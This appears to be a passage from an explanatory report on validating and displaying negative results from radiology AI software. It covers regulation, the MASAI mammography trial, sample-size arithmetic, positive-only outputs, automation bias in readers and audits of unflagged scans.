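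In the UK, approval of the device would not be enough to allow autonomous reporting. The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations cover X-rays, CT scans and mammograms. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, conclude that the regulations currently prohibit autonomous reporting because a human operator must sign the final report. The UK government's *Guidance to the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017* also states that software may support the evaluation of an image but "cannot be used autonomously". The guidance is not binding, and only a court could settle the point. However, two NHS trusts began using software in 2022 and 2023 to issue finished reports on X-rays that it confidently identified as normal.

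Official language can blur the distinction. In June 2026 the British government announced that chest X-ray software would reach every NHS trust in England by 2029. Its *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* calls these tools a "second pair of eyes" for radiologists, but also credits them with helping more than four million patients get a faster diagnosis or "all-clear". A patient could easily conclude that the software had given the all-clear, although that was the radiologist's job.

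In the US, FDA has cleared a few tools, including IDx-DR, to work without a physician reading the image, according to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. FDA does not seem to have authorized any tool to issue normal reports autonomously on chest X-rays or mammograms, and recent decisions do not go that far. Hall (2026), in *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*, describes a September clearance for software that detects and locates abnormalities. In June, Aidoc announced a Breakthrough Device Designation for a program that drafts preliminary chest X-ray reports, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). That designation can speed up FDA's review but does not permit sale.

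Some hospital managers would like to go further. The head of New York's public hospital system told a conference that it could replace "a great deal of radiologists" with AI if regulation allowed, according to Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026). Patients may be less keen. In a survey cited by Nash and colleagues, 80% of respondents supported using AI in radiology but only 5% endorsed autonomous AI.

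### A low score that removes one reader

In the Swedish MASAI trial, whose sensitivity figures appeared in the breast-screening section, a radiologist still read every mammogram, but AI determined which ones got a second reader. In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial's AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those with a score of 10, and one read the rest. According to Lund University, the software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists.

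The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) included those that doctors diagnosed within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. This is a better check than the chest X-ray trial's because it can reveal cancers that both the software and the radiologist missed.

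The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to the two groups. HealthDay reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The result met the trial's test for non-inferiority, meaning the AI-supported method was not worse than double reading by more than a preset margin. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, according to epocrates. An earlier analysis found that the AI method reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

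ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the difference in interval cancers as a 12% reduction. That is too strong. The rates correspond to about 82 cancers in one group and 93 in the other, and a rough calculation gives a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial is good evidence that the new method is not much worse than double reading, but it leaves open whether the method prevents any interval cancers.

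The trial also compared two complete screening procedures, so its overall interval cancer rate combines two effects. Women with high scores may have benefited from the software's marks on their mammograms, while women with low scores had one reader instead of two. The researchers could separate these effects by running the software on the control group's mammograms and comparing interval cancers among low-scoring women in both groups. Even a reassuring result would apply only to mammograms read by one radiologist, and would not show that low-scoring mammograms can safely go unread.

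### Designing a test of a negative result

Before testing a negative result, researchers have to define what it excludes and in whom. Nash and colleagues found no agreed definition of a normal chest X-ray. A worn spine or an old scar may be unremarkable in an 80-year-old but worth reporting in a 20-year-old, and expected changes after surgery are different from complications. A normal image also doesn't mean the patient is well. In their example, a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may still need a CT scan after a normal X-ray.

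A measured residual risk applies only to patients with a similar rate of abnormalities. In the trial by Storey and colleagues, nearly half of the X-rays were abnormal. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* cites rates of 1% to 20% for preventive examinations. If 10% of X-rays were abnormal and the software had the same sensitivity and specificity, the share of normal results that were wrong would fall from 6% to about 0.8%.

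Somebody must also decide before the test how many misses are acceptable. Neither software nor human readers could meet a standard of zero. Nash and colleagues suggest that autonomous software should at least meet the standards set for people who report chest X-rays. They cite studies in which software reached a sensitivity above 99% but a specificity of only 28% to 67%, so between a third and nearly three-quarters of normal X-rays would still go to a radiologist. A hospital would have to accept more misses to reduce that share.

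Checking a low miss rate takes a surprisingly large number of people with the disease. Suppose the software is tested on 300 diseased cases and finds them all. If its true miss rate is m, and a miss in one case doesn't affect the others, the chance of a perfect score is

(1 − m)³⁰⁰

Software that misses one case in 100 would still find all 300 diseased cases in about one of every 20 such tests. Zero misses among 300 therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the true miss rate is no higher than about 1%. Dividing three by the number of diseased cases gives almost the same limit. A single miss among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

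| Diseased cases, with none missed | Highest miss rate still plausible | People to test if 10% have the disease | People to test if 0.6% have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 300 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 1,000 | 16,700 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 3,000 | 50,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 10,000 | 167,000 |

Real tests are often near the top of this table. At a mobile clinic in Western Australia, Google's retinopathy software caught all 39 images that showed disease needing referral, but the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity extended down to 91%. Adding healthy people to the test does not narrow that interval. A vendor can save time by collecting diseased cases from archives, but if the archive contains mostly large, obvious lesions, the results are a poor guide to how the software performs on ordinary patients.

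The test must also count the images that the software could not process (14 of the 188 photographs at the Australian clinic). A clinic can then plan who will examine the patients who get no answer.

Follow-up becomes harder once nobody reads the negatives. Hospitals normally find reporting errors by comparing one reading with another, but Nash and colleagues point out that autonomous reporting leaves no human reading to compare. They suggest sending a random selection of the software's normal X-rays to radiologists.

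Vara's monitoring system tracks changes in mammography machines, the software's operating point, recall rates and cancer detection at each site, and returns a site to full human reading if any of these moves outside set limits. This should catch a sudden failure, such as the software misreading images from a new machine, but a small rise in missed cancers would be much harder to detect. A site that screens 20,000 women a year might find about 120 cancers, and that number commonly varies by about 11 in either direction by chance. If the software began to miss six more cancers a year, the drop would be hard to distinguish from that normal variation, and the missed cancers might not be found until a year or two later.

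### The images left for the readers

Removing normal images also changes the work of the people who read the rest. In an editorial on Gommers and colleagues' eye-tracking study, quoted in Hall's *Mammography Study* (2025), Jeremy Wolfe supposes that 0.4% of women in a North American screening programme have cancer. If software removed half of the mammograms, all of them normal, the base rate among the rest would only double, to 0.8%. Readers should miss slightly fewer cancers at this higher rate, but they would still be looking for something very rare. For half of the remaining mammograms to show cancer, as in many reader experiments, the software would have to remove more than 99% of all mammograms.

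The effect is just as modest for chest X-rays. In the trial by Storey and colleagues, removing the one-fifth of X-rays that appeared normal would have raised the share of abnormal X-rays in the queue from 47% to 57%.

Wolfe's argument also implies a risk when a radiologist still reads the low-scoring images. Suppose the software puts half of the mammograms in a low-risk pile that contains 5% of the cancers. A radiologist reading that pile would encounter one cancer in every 2,500 mammograms (0.04%), a tenth of the usual rate. The rarity of cancer gives the radiologist one reason to search less carefully, and knowing that the software gave these images low scores gives another.

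Nash and colleagues worry about the opposite problem, that radiologists will see too few normal X-rays and lose their sense of what normal looks like. The remaining work would also be more tiring because more of it would be complex, and trainees would get less practice at confidently calling an X-ray normal. One remedy they suggest is to mix some of the X-rays the software called normal back into the queue at random. This could also serve as an audit, but a weak one. If the hospitals in Storey and colleagues' trial had read one in 20 of the normal results, they would have read about 620 extra X-rays over the year, which would have included only one or two of the 31 significant misses.

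## Positive-only outputs and other design responses

Testing a negative result properly takes hundreds of people with the disease and, if the disease is rare, tens of thousands without it. A developer who has not done this can choose a positive-only output, in which the system reports suspected findings but never displays a negative result.

### The case for positive-only outputs

The main argument for positive-only outputs is that a company may claim more than it knows if it labels unflagged scans "negative". It may have shown that its flags bring urgent scans forward without having measured how often unflagged patients are ill. If it leaves the label out, it makes no claim about those patients, and the radiologist has the same job as before. A label can also be very persuasive, as the false "Normal" results on chest X-rays were, and staff can copy it into a record or repeat it to the next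 shift.

The weakness of positive-only outputs is that users can still infer the negatives. If a radiologist knows that the software analyzes every brain scan and flags suspected bleeding, an unflagged scan means the same as one labelled "negative", and that conclusion is wrong just as often. Leaving out the label may discourage this inference, but it doesn't prevent it.

A positive-only output also hides whether the software analyzed an unflagged scan. The developer could fix this by displaying a message whenever the analysis fails, but users could then identify the negatives by elimination, because a scan with neither a flag nor a failure message must have been analyzed and scored below the threshold.

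### One unflagged brain scan under three displays

Suppose an emergency department sends 1,000 brain scans to software that looks for bleeding, and 100 of the patients have a bleed. The software fails to process 100 scans, including ten with bleeds. On the other 900, its sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, so it misses nine bleeds and correctly leaves 729 healthy scans unflagged. A doctor then opens one of the unflagged scans.

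| Display | What the doctor can infer | Risk of bleeding |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The score was below the threshold, or the software never analyzed the scan | 2.3% |
| "No finding" | The software probably ran, but it is unclear what it looked for | 1.2%, if the message appears only after a complete analysis |
| "Analyzed for bleeding, nothing above threshold, bleeding not excluded" | The software ran, looked only for bleeding and gave a score below the threshold | 1.2% |

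The 2.3% risk of a bleed when there is no message is an average of 1.2% for the 738 scans that the software analyzed and 10% for the 100 that it did not. Those 100 scans contain more than half of the unflagged bleeds.

A "No finding" message can be better or worse than a blank screen. If it appears only after a complete analysis, it distinguishes scans with no finding from scans the software failed to analyze. If the software also displays it by default when the analysis fails, the risk is still 2.3%, and the message is false for some of the scans. The message also doesn't name a disease, so a hurried doctor could think it rules out a skull fracture or a blocked artery.

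The longest message solves both problems, but its last part may not help much. "Bleeding not excluded" is true of every unflagged scan, so it adds no information about a particular one, and doctors who see it dozens of times a day will probably stop reading it. A measured figure, such as "about one in 80 scans with this result showed bleeding", would be more useful, but the hospital would have to collect the data first.

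Once the software has analyzed a scan, the evidence about bleeding can be the same with any of the three displays. The choice between them therefore depends partly on how people react to the wording, which only an experiment can show.

### An experiment with blank screens and "Cancer Absent"

*The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) provides the closest test of a positive-only output. It reports four experiments with students at the University of Warwick, none of whom was a radiologist. After some training, each student judged 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained a cancer that the researchers had pasted onto a normal image. A message beside the mammogram gave the result of a simulated detection program.

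| Experiment | Students | Message if the program suspected cancer | Message if it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | "Cancer Present" | None |
| 2 | 39 | "Cancer Likely" | None |
| 3 | 38 | "Cancer Present" | "Cancer Absent" |
| 4 | 36 | "Cancer Likely" | "Cancer Not Likely" |

In every experiment, the program left ten of the 30 cancers and 180 healthy mammograms unflagged. An unflagged mammogram therefore had a 5.3% chance of containing a cancer, whether the screen was blank or showed "Cancer Absent".

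Students missed significantly more cancers when every mammogram had a message than when only some did, and the gap between their misses on unflagged and flagged cancers was wider. Together, these results mean that students missed more of the unflagged cancers after an explicit negative than after a blank screen. False alarms did not differ significantly. The benefit of leaving the screen blank was fairly small, since the choice between messages on some mammograms and messages on all of them explained about 5% of the variation in students' misses once the other factors were set aside.

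Experiment 1 produced the fewest misses overall, and Patterson and Kunar recommend testing its display with medical readers. But the program displayed "Cancer Present" on 110 mammograms, 90 of which were healthy. A hospital could hardly adopt a message that is false about four times out of five, and it would be false even more often in real screening, where far fewer than one in ten mammograms show cancer.

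The experiments also didn't test the main disadvantage of a blank screen, which is that it can mean the program failed to run. The simulated program always ran. Each experiment used different students, which may account for some of the difference between the results. No group worked without the program, so the results don't show whether a blank screen is harmless or only less harmful than "Cancer Absent".

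No published trial seems to have compared a positive-only output with an explicit negative among clinicians using a real system, though recent studies come close. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, readers agreed with the AI in 70% of the cases where it had missed an abnormality, but that figure includes abnormalities they would have missed without the AI.

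A trial could randomly assign clinicians to the three displays in the brain-scan example and include some scans that the software had failed to process. The main outcome would be the share of unflagged bleeds that clinicians missed. To reliably distinguish a 30% miss rate from a 40% one, researchers would need about 350 readings of unflagged bleeds per display, plus somewhat more because readings by the same clinician tend to be similar. They should also ask each clinician which conditions the software had checked for, because a display that reduces misses could still lead to harm with the next patient if clinicians misunderstand what the software covers.

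### Reading the image before the marks appear

Another approach is to delay the output without changing it, so that readers search the whole image before a missing mark can influence them.

In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, Kunar (2022) compared two ways of showing a detection program's marks to 20 people whose only training in reading mammograms was a short introduction. They judged 1,000 mammograms with any marks visible from the start. For another 1,000, they answered before seeing any marks, then answered again. One mammogram in ten contained a cancer. The program marked 60% of the cancers correctly, marked the wrong place on 20% and left 20% unmarked.

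Reading first reduced misses from 29% to 21% without a significant change in false alarms. But the improvement came mainly from cancers with a mark in the wrong place. For cancers with no mark, the difference was not statistically significant, and the data were too weak to show whether reading first helps. The experiment therefore provides little support for reading first, the workflow US rules prescribe, as a solution to missing marks.

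However, participants missed 11% of the correctly marked cancers when they read first, compared with 6% when the marks were there from the start, perhaps because they were reluctant to change an answer they had already given. On average, they spent only about half a second on the second look. Whether the gain on other cancers outweighs this loss depends on the software's sensitivity. Judging from Kunar's figures, it stops doing so at a sensitivity somewhere between 74% and 85%, depending on how she averaged the overall rates. With software that marked 90% of cancers correctly, these participants would have missed more cancers by reading first. Radiologists would presumably take the second look more seriously, so the threshold may be higher for them.

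Expecting help from the software is also a problem. Kunar cites eye-tracking work by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people covered less of the image on their first look if they knew that marks would follow. She argues that her own results count against this "safety net" objection. However, she compared reading first with seeing the marks immediately, while Du-Crow and colleagues compared reading first with having no software, so both findings can be true.

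*Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a meta-analysis of studies on lung nodules, found longer reading times when radiologists read first and then saw the AI's results, though the increase was not statistically significant. Reading times showed no clear change when the results were visible from the start. Sensitivity improved with both methods, but the studies did not allow a direct comparison between them.

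In an emergency, a delayed AI result may come too late. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, gave 35 trauma clinicians simulated cases in which the AI's recommendations appeared after a spoken report on the patient. In about a third of the decisions, the clinician answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared. Holding back a stroke alert until a specialist has read the scan would defeat the alert's purpose, which is to get the specialist to open the scan.

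A hospital that uses this workflow should record the radiologist's first answer, before the AI's results are shown. *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* compared radiologists' reports from before and after they saw the AI's results, and found that they added about seven lesions per 100 breasts after seeing them. The same records could also reveal false reassurance if someone counted the findings that radiologists withdrew after the AI left them unmarked, and checked which were cancers.

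A stricter version hides the AI's result from the radiologist completely. The AI and the radiologist read the mammogram independently, and other readers settle any disagreement, a step called arbitration. A missing mark therefore cannot reassure the radiologist, although it may still influence the arbitrators. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes a trial in which AI replaced one of two radiologists in this way. The screening programme found about as many cancers as before, but arbitration increased by 38%.

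### Marks on request

Software can also show its marks only when the reader asks for them. This spares readers many false marks and keeps them searching on their own, but a correct mark can't help if the reader never asks to see it.

In another experiment with untrained participants, Kunar compared marks shown automatically with marks shown on request. She analyzed results from 19 people, who each judged 1,000 mammograms under each condition. In the request condition, they answered first and could then choose to see any marks.

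| | Automatic marks | Marks on request |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 26% | 32% |
| False alarms | 30% | 17% |

Participants asked to see the marks on only 34% of the mammograms, and not significantly more often when there was a cancer. The extra misses were concentrated among cancers that the program had marked correctly. For unmarked cancers, the difference between the two conditions was not statistically significant. Showing marks only on request nearly halved the false alarms but led to more missed cancers, and it did not clearly help participants find cancers that the program had left unmarked.

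Experienced readers may use such a system better. In *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support*, four screening radiologists and five non-radiologists read 120 cases, 40 of them with cancers that the original screening had missed. They could click on any spot to see whether the software had marked it. Sensitivity, measured at false-alarm rates below 10%, rose from 25.1% without the software to 34.8% with it, and average reading time rose by about a second, to 86 seconds. The non-radiologists improved more than the radiologists, whose sensitivity rose from 24.9% to 29.3%. One of the four radiologists did worse with the software.

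On average, readers neither clicked on nor reported five of the 41 regions where the software had correctly marked a cancer. Because they did not click, they could not tell these cancers from ones the software had missed. The design could also worsen the problem of dismissed findings, because readers click on a spot that looks suspicious and may take the absence of a mark as an all-clear for that spot. The study did not report how often readers changed their minds when no mark appeared.

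### Status messages and "not analyzed"

An explicit "not analyzed" message should be one of the cheapest improvements. In the brain-scan example, it would appear on 100 of the 1,000 scans. Ten of those 100 patients have a bleed, compared with one in 82 among patients whose scans were analyzed but not flagged, so extra care with the unanalyzed scans would be about eight times as productive. The hospital could also send the failures to technical staff, who might fix the problem and run the software again before the doctor opens the scan.

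But people do not always treat an explicit "no result" as neutral. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians from nine US states. The clinicians worked through written cases of patients who were short of breath because of pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or some combination of these. Each clinician did three cases without AI and then six with it. One group saw the AI's predictions for all three conditions. For the other group, the researchers withheld the wrong predictions and a few correct ones, and displayed "the model defers to you" in their place.

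Wrong predictions reduced the accuracy of treatment decisions from 62% to 50%. Withholding them recovered part of the lost accuracy, but clinicians were then significantly more likely than without AI to leave a condition untreated when it needed treatment. The increase was largest among those who had never used AI in their practice. All the clinicians had ticked a box to confirm that the AI might or might not predict that the patient had the condition and that they should judge for themselves.

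One possible explanation is that the AI still displayed predictions for the other conditions. A doctor who sees a high score for pneumonia and no score for heart failure may treat the pneumonia without checking for heart failure. If so, a "not analyzed" message is riskier beside other results than on its own. Fatigue may also have contributed, because the cases without AI always came first.

More encouragingly, *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) found that people judged conservation data more accurately when they were told that the AI had deferred to them but were not shown its prediction. Such messages may also affect how people respond to later flags. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues had an AI withhold its advice on randomly chosen personal finance decisions. Participants who considered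 themselves experts became more willing to accept the advice they did get, while the others tended to become less willing. If the same happened in hospitals, a run of "not analyzed" messages could make trainees more likely to dismiss a correct flag, but financial decisions are very different from medical ones.

Longer messages also take attention away from the patient. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), physicians' comments suggested that detailed displays of treatment options were more tiring than a single recommendation and left them less time for the case. This is weak evidence about a one-line status message. A sensible compromise might be to show the AI's scope in a fixed place on the screen and use a conspicuous message only when the analysis has failed.

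### Lower thresholds

Lowering the alert threshold leaves fewer diseased patients unflagged but causes more false alarms. The number of extra false alarms for each extra case found depends heavily on the base rate. Suppose a lower threshold raises sensitivity from 90% to 95% and reduces specificity from 90% to 80%. Among 10,000 women in screening, 60 of whom have cancer, the software would flag three more cancers and 994 more healthy women. If a reader took one minute to dismiss each false flag, the extra ones would add nearly 17 hours of work. Among 10,000 patients in diagnosis, half of whom have the disease, the software would flag 250 more diseased patients and 500 more healthy ones. That is two extra false alarms for each extra case found, compared with about 331 in screening.

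Radiologists eventually resent false flags or stop attending to them, and those who reject nearly every flag can easily reject a correct one. In the survey by Del Gaizo and colleagues, a third of the radiologists said the time they spent on false alerts outweighed the benefits of the bleeding-detection software. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* cites an early study in which radiologists rejected 97.4% of the software's marks on mammograms.

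A lower threshold also makes a missing flag more reassuring. In this example, a missing flag cuts the odds of disease sixteenfold instead of ninefold. If readers therefore searched unflagged images less carefully, part of the benefit would disappear, although three fewer women would be exposed to that risk.

### Checking a sample of unflagged cases

Whichever of these designs a hospital uses, someone still has to review unflagged cases to find out how many diseased patients the software did not flag, though a random sample is usually enough.

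The arithmetic is the same as for testing a negative result. If 1% of the unflagged cases contain disease, an audit of 300 of them has about a 95% chance of finding at least one miss. The table applies this calculation to the system from the first section, with sensitivity and specificity both at 90%.

| Setting | Residual risk | Chance of finding a miss among 300 | Cases to review for a 95% chance |
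|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 0.07% | 18% | about 4,500 |
| Triage | 1.9% | 99.7% | about 155 |
| Diagnosis | 10% | almost certain | 29 |

Finding one miss only confirms that the software is imperfect, and estimating the residual risk takes more cases. If the auditors found three misses among 300 cases, the true risk could be from 0.2% to 2.9%. If they found none, it could still be about 1%, which is more than ten times the screening figure in the table.

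The calculation also assumes that the auditors find every case of disease. If they caught only 80%, the chance of finding at least one miss among the 300 would fall from 95% to 91%. Missing flags could reassure the auditors too, so the hospital should hide the software's results from them and mix in some flagged cases.

The sample should include cases the software never processed, but auditors should count them separately. In the brain-scan example, a sample of 300 unflagged scans would include about 36 unprocessed ones, which would contain about half of the bleeds in the sample. A manager who saw only the total number of bleeds might lower the threshold when the real problem was the connection to the scanner.

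Reviewing only the cases on which the software and the radiologist disagreed takes less work, but it leaves out the ones they both missed. In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, two radiologists and three programs all called 3,517 of 3,902 brain scans negative. The researchers sent the other 385 for further review, which confirmed 176 bleeds, including eight that both radiologists had missed. Five negative readings make a bleed unlikely, but if even 1% of the 3,517 scans contained one, the study would have missed 35. Reviewing a random 300 of those 3,517 scans would have been a reasonable check.

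At ten minutes each, 300 scans take a radiologist 50 hours to audit. The audit may also come too late to help the patients in the sample. A review after a month could still bring a woman with a slow-growing breast cancer back for treatment, but a patient with a brain hemorrhage would need one within hours.
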